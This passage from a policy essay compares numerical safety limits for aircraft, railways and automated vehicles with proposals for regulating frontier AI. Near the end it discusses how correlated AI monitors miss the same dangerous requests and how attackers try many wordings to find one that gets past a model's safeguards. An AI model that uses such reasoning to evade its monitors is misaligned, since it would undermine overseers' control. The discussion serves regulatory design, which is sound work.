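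Amodei's speed limit is a milder rule of this kind. It would bar developers from using a much more capable new model to help develop later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates with high uncertainty that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Officials could enforce the wait without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, much as an EPA inspector can check a filter without estimating anyone's risk of cancer. But the EPA calculated the risk before it wrote its rules, and nobody has calculated how much risk would remain after a 90-day wait. The rule would therefore provide more time without establishing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

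In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) questions the proposal's underlying assumption that careful operation and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. If they cannot, a government that honestly applied a strict criterion would have to block every sufficiently powerful model, which would amount to the pause that Amodei rejects.

### Capture, expertise and competition

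The proposal comes from a company it would regulate. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks had already objected that the leaked bill, which applied to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, would eventually cover much smaller start-ups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). The June framework is meant to limit this by covering only companies with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending.

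Critics of the industry worry instead that the rules will be too lenient. When Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should regulate itself. Noah (2026) urged the government in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* not to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

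Both dangers are real, but they are reasons to take the drafting away from the companies, not to let them keep setting the level of risk. A published criterion would also make capture easier to detect. When Britain's nuclear regulator proposed relaxing its dose benchmark in 2026, anyone could see the change and object. Officials who decide each case under a vague standard can relax it without anyone noticing. Westover warns that they might also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety.

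Weak expertise is harder to fix. Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist, and the Institute for Security and Technology notes that most of what OpenAI's proposed regime needs, including threshold definitions, has yet to be developed, much of it by policymakers. Anthropic suggests licensing evaluators, funding them from a common pool and assigning them to developers at random, so that companies cannot choose a lenient one. These measures would do more for evaluators' independence than for their knowledge. Placing evaluators inside companies, which Anthropic has begun to do voluntarily, would help officials learn what developers know.

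Lifland accepts that contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment, but still supports giving government the power to block models. Lifland argues that even a flawed government decision is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities for the public. This seems right about who should decide, but it doesn't make the decisions reliable. An agency that knows less than the companies it regulates may block the wrong models or approve almost everything.

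Competition with China is the objection most likely to sway American politicians. The NRC can set a goal for American reactors without much concern for how France runs its own, because most of the harm from an accident would fall nearby. But a developer abroad could release an AI model that an American agency had refused to approve, and Americans would still face the danger. Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with tighter controls on chip exports, a ban on remote access to data centres and better protection against theft, so that American companies can slow down. Westover adds that Chinese developers rely heavily on American advances, so a slowdown in the United States would slow them too.

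These arguments support a delay of months better than a delay of years. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. If Lifland is right, a national regulator could enforce a moderate limit on its own, but not a very strict one. The acceptable level of risk would then depend partly on how far ahead American companies were, which is unrelated to how much risk the public is willing to accept.

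The proposal has also been poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed, and that enough Republicans could vote to override a veto but were unlikely to.

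## Aircraft and railway approval: one catastrophic failure in a billion hours

Amodei wants a government agency to be able to block dangerous AI models. Aviation authorities already have that power over aircraft and combine it with a numerical guideline. Before airlines can carry passengers in a new type of airliner, its manufacturer needs a type certificate from an authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's guideline for equipment such as flight controls and hydraulics is that any one failure likely to destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or 114,000 years of continuous flying.

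### The rule and the official guidance

The law does not state the one-in-a-billion figure. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) introduced the current rule, which requires each catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable" and not to result from a single failure. A failure condition is a dangerous state caused by one or more faults, such as the loss of all control over the aircraft's pitch. It is catastrophic if it would kill at least two people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The rule explains "extremely improbable" only in words, as a condition that nobody expects to occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of that type.

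The figure of one in a billion comes from the FAA's advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The circular allows less serious failures to happen more often. The limit is about one in ten million flight hours for "hazardous" conditions, which could kill a small number of people, and one in 100,000 for "major" ones, which could injure passengers or add significantly to the crew's work.

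The circular has no legal force, and a manufacturer may propose another way to comply. The FAA may accept a calculated probability of up to three times the limit, but a favourable calculation is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. Legally, the figure is closer to HSE's risk bands than to the Dutch limit for hazardous sites. But a manufacturer that ignores it must convince the FAA in some other way before it can deliver an aircraft, so the guidance constrains manufacturers more than HSE's bands constrain an ordinary factory.

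### From an accident record to a design target

British officials worked out the figure for Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which they began preparing to certify in the 1960s. According to the FAA, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of them. They reasoned that Concorde's systems should do no worse:

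1/1,000,000 × 10% = 1 in 10 million flight hours

This target covered all the systems together, which made it hard to use. Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA) later explained the problem in guidance with the same title as the FAA's, JAA's *System Design and Analysis*. Nobody could tell whether a design met the target until engineers had analysed every system numerically. The British officials therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

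1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion flight hours

The hydraulics team could then work to its own limit without waiting for the autopilot team. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the number since.

| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Severe accidents from all causes | 1 per million hours | Accident data, rounded |
| Share due to aircraft systems | 10% | Rough estimate from accident data |
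| Target for all systems together | 1 in 10 million hours | Policy choice that new designs should be no worse |
| Catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft | 100 | Assumption |
| Limit for each condition | 1 in a billion hours | Convention of dividing the target equally |

The JAA guidance states that the assumption of 100 conditions is arbitrary. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would meet the guideline for every condition but have three times the intended risk.

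Accounts of the starting rate also differ. *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) gives roughly four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. Systems would then have caused about four accidents per ten million hours, and authorities tightened this to one per ten million to improve safety. In the FAA's account, new designs only had to match the existing record. *Regulatory Article 1230*, which covers British military aircraft, starts directly from a rate of about one crash with technical causes per ten million hours. The accounts may count different kinds of accident in different decades. But they all reach the same result, so the appeal of a round number that designers could achieve probably mattered too.

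A large fleet can have several catastrophic accidents even if every failure condition meets the one-in-a-billion limit. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, a total of 90 million hours. A single failure condition at the limit has about a 9% chance of occurring in that time, which roughly fits the legal definition of "extremely improbable". But if all 100 conditions are at the limit, the expected number of catastrophic accidents is nine. The FAA says its figures are not goals or expectations for the accident rate. The figures also don't depend on the number of passengers, so the limit is the same for an aircraft with 50 seats as for one with 500.

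Airliners now crash far less often than they did in the 1960s. If authorities repeated the calculation with an accident rate ten times lower, the limit for each condition would be one in ten billion hours. The FAA keeps the old figure because aircraft designed with this guidance have proved acceptably safe in service. The main argument for the number is now decades of experience with using it, rather than the estimate that produced it.

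### Failures that the number does not cover

A manufacturer cannot use a low probability to justify a part whose failure alone would bring down the aircraft. If a valve fails only once in ten billion hours but its failure would cause a crash, the design still needs a second valve or some other protection. The FAA exempts failures so implausible that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree they would not happen, but manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue that a failure qualifies. The ban on catastrophic single failures was long-standing FAA guidance, and the 2024 rule states it explicitly.

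The ban also makes the number easier to check. Suppose the main valve fails once in a million hours, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the backup has already failed without anyone noticing. The probability of losing both is

1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a billion per hour

Engineers can compare both rates with maintenance records, but they could never observe a rate of one in a billion directly. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If contaminated fluid could jam both valves at once, the FAA treats the two failures as one. Where two failures could together cause a catastrophe and one might stay hidden for several flights, the 2024 rule itself limits the probability of the hidden failures to 1 in 1,000. The manufacturer must also show that further protection is impractical, much as a British employer must under ALARP.

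Software has no comparable failure rate, because it does not wear out. A programming error is there from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur. The JAA considered it infeasible to assess the number or kind of errors that remain after testing. Manufacturers instead usually follow DO-178C, a process standard from the industry body RTCA. It has five levels, from A, for software that could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives and level D has 26. At level A, developers must trace each requirement through to the code and its tests, and people who did not write the code must verify much of the work.

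The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats level A as a way to express "extremely improbable" in terms of confidence in the development process. This is a reasonable way to manage errors that nobody can count, but it does not show that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. Aviation thus relies on a process standard for software, as makers of infusion pumps do for risk in general. But in aviation, the severity of a possible failure determines how demanding the process must be, and the authority reviews the severity classification.

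The calculation also leaves out most human behaviour. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to pilots' errors. Analysts may assume that the crew will respond correctly to a failure if they can recognise it and deal with it without an excessive workload. The FAA's definition of external events excludes sabotage and other intentional acts, whereas deliberate misuse is one of the main dangers of frontier AI.

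### The Boeing 737 MAX

How often a failure is allowed to happen depends on how dangerous the manufacturer thinks it would be. Boeing misjudged this disastrously for MCAS, part of the 737 MAX's flight control software. The aircraft's new engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions, and MCAS pushed it down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but a high reading from just one could activate MCAS.

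The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing classified an unintended activation of the MCAS software in normal flight as "major". The probability limit for a major failure is 10,000 times higher than for a catastrophic one. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar fault, killing 157.

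Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS controlled. It had not simulated the sensor failure, which also made the captain's control column shake and set off airspeed and altitude warnings. Boeing assumed that the crew would quickly recognise the problem and, if it continued, follow an existing procedure. The NTSB found these assumptions consistent with FAA requirements and guidance. Another crew had switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, but crews could not be relied on to respond as Boeing expected.

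Suppose unintended activation happened once in 100,000 hours, the most the FAA allows for a major failure. To keep the risk of a crash to one in a billion, no more than one crew in 10,000 could respond wrongly:

1/100,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in a billion

Nobody had shown that crews were nearly that dependable. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, the guidance on single failures would have ruled out relying on one sensor, however rarely it failed. The FAA's review of the aircraft (2022) listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue. Stricter software development alone would probably not have helped, because MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do.

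After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell crews how to respond. Its analysts estimated in December 2018 that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA had the power to ground the aircraft, but it let airlines keep flying it while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded it only after the second crash. It lifted the ban in November 2020.

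In a 2024 circular, the FAA tells manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise a warning and to consider what happens if they respond late. But manufacturers still carry out the safety assessments, and the FAA reviews them. Vincent adds that no systematic process checks whether the assumptions remain valid throughout an aircraft's life. Capability thresholds for AI have a similar weakness. If a developer wrongly concludes that its model is below a threshold, the safeguards required above that threshold never apply.

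### Three ways to accept a railway risk

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) covers significant changes to a railway, such as new signalling, and does not always require a company to estimate a probability. For each hazard, the company can follow a recognised code of practice, compare the new system with a similar one that has proved acceptably safe, or estimate the risk explicitly. An independent body checks how the company has applied the regulation's method.

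Codes and comparisons save a lot of work when the technology is familiar. They also leave the acceptable level of risk to whoever wrote the code or approved the older system. They would be a weak basis for approving frontier AI, because there are few mature codes and no authority approved the earlier models against a public limit. A developer that compared a new model with its last one would mostly be relying on its own previous judgement.

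Companies that explicitly estimate the risk of a technical failure can use common European targets. The European Commission (2015) set a limit of one failure in a billion operating hours ("highly improbable") where a failure could lead directly to an accident with many deaths, and one in ten million ("improbable") where the accident would typically affect very few people. A company that meets the relevant target does not have to reduce that risk further.

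The stricter figure matches the one in aviation, but the railway target does not depend on an assumed number of failure conditions. A train with 200 critical functions, each at the limit, would therefore have 20 times the risk of a train with ten. The European Commission renamed the figures from "risk acceptance criteria" to "harmonised design targets" to distinguish them from decisions about operational risk and the railway as a whole. The targets are meant to help countries recognise one another's approvals. They therefore constrain regulators as well as companies, as the NRC's safety goals do, by limiting how strict a target one country can demand of equipment from another.

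The EU has separate safety targets for each country's railways. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Assessment of achievement of safety targets* (2023) compares recent deaths and serious injuries with reference values based on data from 2004 to 2009, counting a serious injury as a tenth of a death. A country with a reference value of 10 would still pass if its actual figure fell to 4 and then doubled to 8. The agency warned of this problem in 2023 and recommended new reference values, and its *Assessment of achievement of safety targets* (2026) still acknowledges that the existing ones are out of date.

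The 2023 assessment found a possible deterioration in Czechia, Germany, Portugal and Slovakia. Their governments had to send the European Commission a report on the likely causes, but no trains had to stop. If a country exceeds its reference value by more than 20%, the agency leaves out its worst recent accident if that accident was more severe than any in the reference period. This rule makes sense for tracking ordinary safety, because one crash can distort a small country's figures. For AI, the same rule would exclude the unprecedented catastrophes that people most want to prevent.

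### Conditions that frontier AI does not meet

Aviation's figures depend on decades of accident reports and on failure records for individual parts. Frontier AI developers have no such record of catastrophes, and it isn't clear what unit they should measure risk by. One flight hour is roughly as dangerous as another, but someone might spend an hour with an AI model planning dinner or trying to make a weapon. New airliners also tend to resemble earlier ones, so past accidents are some guide to future risk, whereas a new AI model may be dangerous because it can do something no earlier model could.

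AI safeguards are also less likely to fail independently. Suppose two monitoring systems each miss one dangerous request in 1,000. If their errors are independent, one in a million will get past both. But if they are copies of the same model, they may miss the same requests, and the combined miss rate could be close to one in 1,000. Attackers will also search for requests that get past both.

The single-failure rule could still be useful for AI because a regulator can apply it without estimating a probability. A developer would have to assume that any one safeguard fails and show that the others would still prevent a catastrophe. Two monitors built on the same model would count as one safeguard unless the developer could show that their errors were independent.

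Frontier AI has no equivalent of a type certificate, and developers do not need approval before releasing a model, even in the EU. An approval authority would also need enough expertise to challenge a developer's judgement of how dangerous a model is. The FAA accepted Boeing's classification of MCAS even though it had certified airliners for decades.

Aircraft manufacturers want common standards so that they can sell the same design everywhere. Almost all the organisations that commented on the FAA's 2024 rule asked for a closer match with EASA's version, and the FAA largely agreed. In doing so, it moved a proposed 1-in-1,000 limit on a broader group of hidden failures out of the rule and into guidance. The industry's interest in common rules therefore gave it influence over how strict they were. AI developers also have reason to fear one another's accidents, but they can already release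 models in most countries without approval. A common approval standard would therefore save them little work until several governments made approval compulsory.

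## Approval of automated vehicles: comparison with a human driver

Carmakers, unlike developers of general-purpose AI models, need approval before they can sell driverless vehicles in the European Union. An approval authority must first examine the automated driving system, the hardware and software that do all the driving. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle is no more dangerous than one with a human driver. United Nations and British rules use a similar comparison, but the result depends heavily on which human driver they use as the standard.

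### The European Union's rules

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that operate within a fixed area, vehicles that travel a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking, all of which must be free of "unreasonable" risk. ISO 26262 uses the same word, but the regulation defines it by comparison with human driving. A risk is unreasonable if the overall danger to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

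The Commission leaves it to the manufacturer to turn this comparison into a limit. Under point 7.1.1 of Annex II, "the manufacturer shall define the acceptance criteria" for residual risk. The manufacturer must consider accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art, where such information is available. In a footnote, the Commission suggests an "indicative" criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. The manufacturer may use another measure if it shows that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk.

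Other parts of the regulation are much stricter. At speeds of up to 60 km/h in towns and on rural roads, the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

There is also a rule for cars that cut in. It assumes that an automated car with belted passengers starts to brake after 0.1 seconds, takes another 0.3 seconds to reach full braking, and then slows by 6 metres per second every second. If it is approaching the other car at 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second), it needs

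0.1 + 0.3/2 + 16.7/(2 × 6) = 1.64 seconds

The automated car must therefore avoid a collision if the other car has been visible long enough and cuts in at least 1.64 seconds before impact. For drivers approaching a junction, the same regulation assumes a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. A human with that reaction time would need about 3 seconds to avoid the same collision. The Commission has set a performance requirement here that many human drivers could not meet, and the manufacturer can't replace it with a weaker one just by citing average driving.

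### One death in ten million hours

Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, which is guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe the footnote as "merely one example" of how to use accident data. They trace the figure to EU data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars, but their guidance on safety targets doesn't show the calculation. A rough check gives a similar result. About 20,000 people die on EU roads each year. If vehicles there spend 100 billion hours on the road (3.5 trillion kilometres at an average of 35 km/h), the rate is

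20,000 ÷ 100 billion = 2 deaths in 10 million hours

On these assumptions, the footnote's figure is about half the average risk of driving today. Someone who spent an hour a day in a vehicle that just met it would have a yearly risk of death of at most 1 in 27,000, even if every victim were a passenger. This is below HSE's upper limit for the public but far above the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. Like Chauncey Starr's estimates, the footnote's figure is based on the assumption that an existing risk is an accepted one.

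To compare a vehicle with the limit, engineers can estimate how often it will meet each dangerous situation and how often the result will be fatal. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van once in 1,000 hours, and simulations show that one such encounter in 50,000 kills the pedestrian:

1/1,000 × 1/50,000 = 2 deaths in 100 million hours

This situation alone would account for a fifth of the permitted risk. The engineers then combine the results for all situations. Ciuffo and colleagues warn that simply adding them can mislead, because much of the remaining danger comes from rare conditions. Engineers can also replay recorded trips with new software, or break a failure into several independent faults and test each one, much as aircraft engineers do.

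The choice of which human-driven vehicle to compare an automated vehicle with can change how much risk is allowed. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest comparing robotaxis with taxis, shuttles with buses, and hub-to-hub vehicles with trucks, but the manufacturer chooses. If local buses were involved in one death per 20 million hours and taxis in one per 5 million, the maker of an eight-seat shuttle could allow four times as much risk by persuading the authority that the shuttle was more like a taxi.

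Ciuffo and colleagues acknowledge that overall accident figures do not separate careful drivers from the rest. They suggest that a manufacturer could compensate for this with a stricter limit, and that tightening the limit over time may be good practice, but neither is compulsory. Where good data do not exist, the manufacturer may propose a criterion based on expert judgement.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026 but left point 7.1.1 and its footnote unchanged. It revised some definitions and the rules on suppliers, and added technical requirements for valet parking. The new requirements prepare for the end of a cap on valet-parking vehicles. Under the existing small-series scheme, a manufacturer may register no more than 1,500 vehicles of one type per year in the EU.

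The cap limits total deaths in a way that the fatality rate alone does not. If 1,500 vehicles each drove 3,000 hours a year and just met the rate in the footnote, they would cause 0.45 deaths a year. A million such vehicles would cause 300. If the engineers had underestimated the risk tenfold, the small fleet would kill four or five people a year and the large one 3,000.

### Approval and what follows it

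The manufacturer must show that the vehicle is no riskier than manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. It can't rely on computer simulations alone. The approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, spot-checks the manufacturer's safety argument. It chooses the test conditions, observes the vehicle on a track and in real traffic, and simulates faults in individual parts.

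Once the authority is satisfied, the residual risk counts under the regulation as acceptable "for the entry into service of the vehicle type". The manufacturer remains responsible for safety over the system's lifetime. The manufacturer proposes the level of acceptable risk, but a public authority can reject it before anyone buys the vehicle. The weakness is that the authority has no binding overall figure to apply, so officials in two countries could accept different criteria for similar vehicles.

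Manufacturers must report serious crashes without delay and, within a month, any problem they need to fix. Each year they must show that performance on the road matches what the authority assessed. Their safety management system needs a certificate, which lasts at most three years. The authority must withdraw the certificate if it finds major failings and the manufacturer does not deal with them immediately, and the vehicle may then lose its approval too.

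### The United Nations' competent and careful driver

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted two parallel texts on automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that No. 185 is binding in countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan, and that these countries recognise one another's approvals. No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American traffic safety regulator, each country in this wider group should consider putting the template into national law, and must explain in writing if it decides it can't.

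Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations' formal notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* instead reported that it would take effect in about a month.

Both texts require an automated system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This requirement seems stricter than the EU's comparison with a manually driven vehicle, but it is still not numerical. UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, describes the driver as a "general concept" in its *ADS guidance and interpretation document* and expects manufacturers to explain how they apply it. They may use accident data from a selected group of drivers, a list of careful behaviours, or both. UNECE does not presume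 either approach is better.

UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that the drafters relied more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The quality of the authority granting approval is therefore especially important. Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for authorities applied to countries that receive approvals, and Britain's representative replied that they applied only to countries that grant them. A country may therefore have to accept another's judgement of what a careful driver would do, and manufacturers may look for the most lenient authority. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that officials and companies began discussing how to interpret the regulation at a workshop in October. These discussions may reduce the differences between authorities.

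### Britain's statement of safety principles

In Britain, Parliament chose the benchmark in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires the transport secretary to publish safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be. The transport secretary must have particular regard to the principles when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely, and must report every year on how authorised vehicles perform.

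The draft standard in the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) requires automated vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers, the lowest level the Act allows. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence had found this level unambitious. The department replied that nobody had defined a higher standard, and that adopting one would depart from the UN regulation and delay vehicles that could save lives.

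The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, risk varies between types of road, and collision statistics arrive too late to inform the decision to authorise a vehicle. These are good reasons not to make accident statistics the only test, but weaker reasons against publishing a figure for the yearly review, when the fleet will have produced some data.

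The draft contains ten principles about driving behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, responding to hazards early and driving predictably. British driving examiners have helped adapt their assessment methods to automated vehicles. The Dutch approval authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping. It would define a careful driver as one good enough to start training as an examiner.

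The Department for Transport expects vehicles that behave like careful drivers to lead to fewer casualties. This is plausible, but an examiner learns less from a driving test about a machine than about a person. Someone who stops for one pedestrian will almost certainly recognise another who is carrying a ladder, but software may not. The examiner would have to test software in many more unusual situations before drawing the same conclusion about it.

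The main British standard for authorising driverless vehicles is still a draft. The consultation on it ended on 9 September 2026, and the final statement is due to go to Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* planned for the remaining legislation by the second half of 2027.

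### Average drivers, careful drivers and total deaths

In 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission considered three standards: safer than the average driver, as safe as a competent and careful driver, and as safe as a driver who never causes an accident. Some of those they consulted thought all three were too low. In 2017, a German government ethics commission had proposed another test, a "positive balance of risks", meaning that automated driving should cause less harm than human driving.

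Suppose human drivers in one city drive for 100 million hours and are involved in 20 fatal crashes, each killing one person. Careful drivers account for 80 million of those hours and 8 of the deaths, a rate of 10 deaths per 100 million hours. Drunk, tired and distracted drivers account for the other 20 million hours and 12 deaths. Suppose also that other people cause six in ten of the fatal crashes that involve careful drivers.

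| Benchmark | Deaths allowed per 100 million hours |
|---|---|
| Average driver | 20 |
| Careful driver | 10 |
| Driver who never causes an accident | 6 |
| Positive risk balance, replacing average drivers | Just under 20 |
| Positive risk balance, replacing careful drivers | Just under 10 |
| Positive risk balance, replacing average drivers but with 50% more driving | Just under 13.3 |

The last three rows differ because a positive risk balance depends on what would have happened without the automated vehicles. A robotaxi with 15 deaths per 100 million hours reduces deaths if it replaces average drivers, but increases them if it replaces careful professionals. If cheap robotaxis also increased driving from 100 million to 150 million hours, deaths would rise from 20 to 22.5 despite the lower rate. A manufacturer can control how its vehicle drives, but has much less control over how many people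 switch to it from trains. The second aim of the British Act, safer roads overall, is therefore more a test of the whole policy than of one vehicle.

Careful driving is the best of these benchmarks for approving a vehicle. The average includes drunk drivers, and a company that sells thousands of identical vehicles has little excuse for matching them. But a stricter benchmark can lead to more deaths. Suppose average drivers have 20 deaths per 100 million hours and the vehicle that would replace them has 12. Refusing it until it reaches 10 means 8 more deaths for every 100 million hours driven during the delay. An authority could still reasonably refuse the vehicle if it expected the refusal to produce a better one soon.

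The best current systems may do well on any of these benchmarks. The British department cites research by the robotaxi company Waymo, which found that its vehicles had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 56.7 million miles without anyone at the wheel. If deaths fell by the same proportion, the 20 deaths in the example would fall to 3. The research covers one company's vehicles in the United States, and deaths are too rare to establish a fatality rate from that mileage. The choice of benchmark will probably matter most for weaker competitors that want to enter the market.

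### Lower totals and higher risk for some people

Total deaths can fall while the risk to some road users rises. Suppose the 20 people killed in the example were 12 vehicle occupants and 8 pedestrians, and automated vehicles reduce occupant deaths to 3 but raise pedestrian deaths to 12. The total falls to 15, so the vehicles pass any test based on average drivers, but pedestrians are 50% more likely to die. Most of the benefit goes to people who chose to ride in the vehicles, while pedestrians, who made no such choice, bear the additional risk.

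The EU's rule for each scenario would catch this if the manufacturer assessed pedestrian crossings separately. But the result depends on how finely engineers divide the scenarios. If they combined day and night, better performance in daylight could hide more deaths after dark. The regulation also forbids a system from prioritising its occupants' lives over those of people outside.

Britain's draft principles would have vehicles avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". This could be more lenient than the EU's rule, since it seems to permit a proportionate increase, and the draft doesn't define "disproportionate". Some flexibility is reasonable, because a strict rule applied to every scenario could keep out a vehicle that halved deaths in every group but was slightly worse at avoiding fallen motorcyclists. It is much harder to justify making a whole group, such as pedestrians,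 less safe to make passengers safer.

Such a trade-off may not be necessary. According to the British department, Waymo reports 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists than human drivers would have had. An authority could therefore realistically require automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers for each of these groups.

### Differences from general-purpose AI

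Vehicle approval depends heavily on the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to drive. A manufacturer might limit a shuttle to one district, in daylight, without snow, which lets engineers list most of the situations it will meet. The shuttle must recognise when it is about to leave those conditions and stop safely. A general-purpose AI model has no such boundary. A developer can forbid certain uses and train the model to refuse them, but a user can disguise a forbidden request as a permitted one.

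The human benchmark also works badly for catastrophic misuse. A careful biologist would never knowingly help a terrorist, so "as safe as a careful expert" would mean never helping one, which nobody can guarantee. A comparison with average experts would allow too much. Suppose people use a model for biological advice for 2 billion hours a year. A human expert works about 2,000 hours a year, so the model does the work of a million experts. If the model were as likely per hour to help an attacker as a human expert, releasing it would add as much risk as adding a million experts to the world. A robotaxi mostly replaces trips that somebody would have driven anyway, so an equal risk per hour leaves the total risk roughly the same.

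The risk from deliberate attacks is also hard to estimate. EU rules require manufacturers to consider tampering and to meet a separate UN regulation on cybersecurity, but Ciuffo and colleagues concede that there is little experience of estimating the risk that remains. The usual method weights each situation by how often it occurs in traffic, whereas attackers look for the situations in which a system fails. Suppose an AI model's safeguards fail for one in 10,000 wordings of a dangerous request. An ordinary user will almost never find such a wording, but an attacker whose software tries 10,000 wordings at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and may then share it with others.

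Frequent updates are a smaller obstacle. Vehicles also receive new software, and the EU requires a certified process for managing updates and an identifier that links each version to its approval. An AI authority could use the same system and require new approval only for major changes. But although a shuttle normally does the same job after a software update, a general-purpose model may gain an ability that the authority never tested. The authority would therefore have to test for dangerous new abilities before deciding whether a change was minor.

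The cap on small series is easier to copy. An authority could let a developer offer a new AI model to a limited number of vetted users, and lift the limit if few problems appeared. This would work well for harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice. It would protect less against a catastrophe that needs only one malicious user, and not at all against someone stealing the model before release.

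### Approval for narrower uses

The case for prior approval is strongest for AI models with a specific job. Of the two companies described earlier, one lets its scan-reading software miss 1 tumour in 50 and the other 1 in 200. An authority could test both companies' software and a group of careful radiologists on the same 10,000 scans, all with confirmed tumours. If the radiologists missed 100, the first company's software would fail with about 200 misses, and the second's would pass with about 50. Chance would rarely change the second result by more than about 15 misses.

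This test is more convincing than an estimate of deaths per hour of driving because the errors are frequent enough to count before release. The authority could also require the software to match the radiologists for each group of patients, so that better results for older women could not offset worse ones for younger women. It would need to limit false alarms as well, since software that flagged every scan would miss no tumours.

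The same approach could suit a model that handles routine repeat prescriptions or one that steers warehouse vehicles. In both cases, the operator can restrict what the system does, human performance at the job is measurable, and mistakes usually become apparent. Few attackers would gain much by defeating the system. An outside body would then assess the product before it could hurt anyone, using a standard based on careful human work instead of one chosen by the company.

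The benchmark would need regular review. Once most radiologists use AI, few will be left to show how well people do without it, and the best comparison may be a doctor and software working together. The supplier would also have to keep the version of the model that the authority tested, or repeat the tests after changing it. That would slow improvements, but hospitals already accept similar delays for other devices.

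Approval of this kind would cover the product but not the general-purpose model it might be built on. Software that finds tumours better than any radiologist could run on a model that also helps someone design a virus, and testing the software on 10,000 scans would not reveal that danger.

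## Numbers proposed for advanced AI and whether compliance can be shown

Most of the numerical limits researchers have proposed for advanced AI concern events that have never happened, such as human extinction, whereas missed tumours are common enough to count. The stricter the limit, the more evidence it takes to show that a developer meets it.

### Proposed limits

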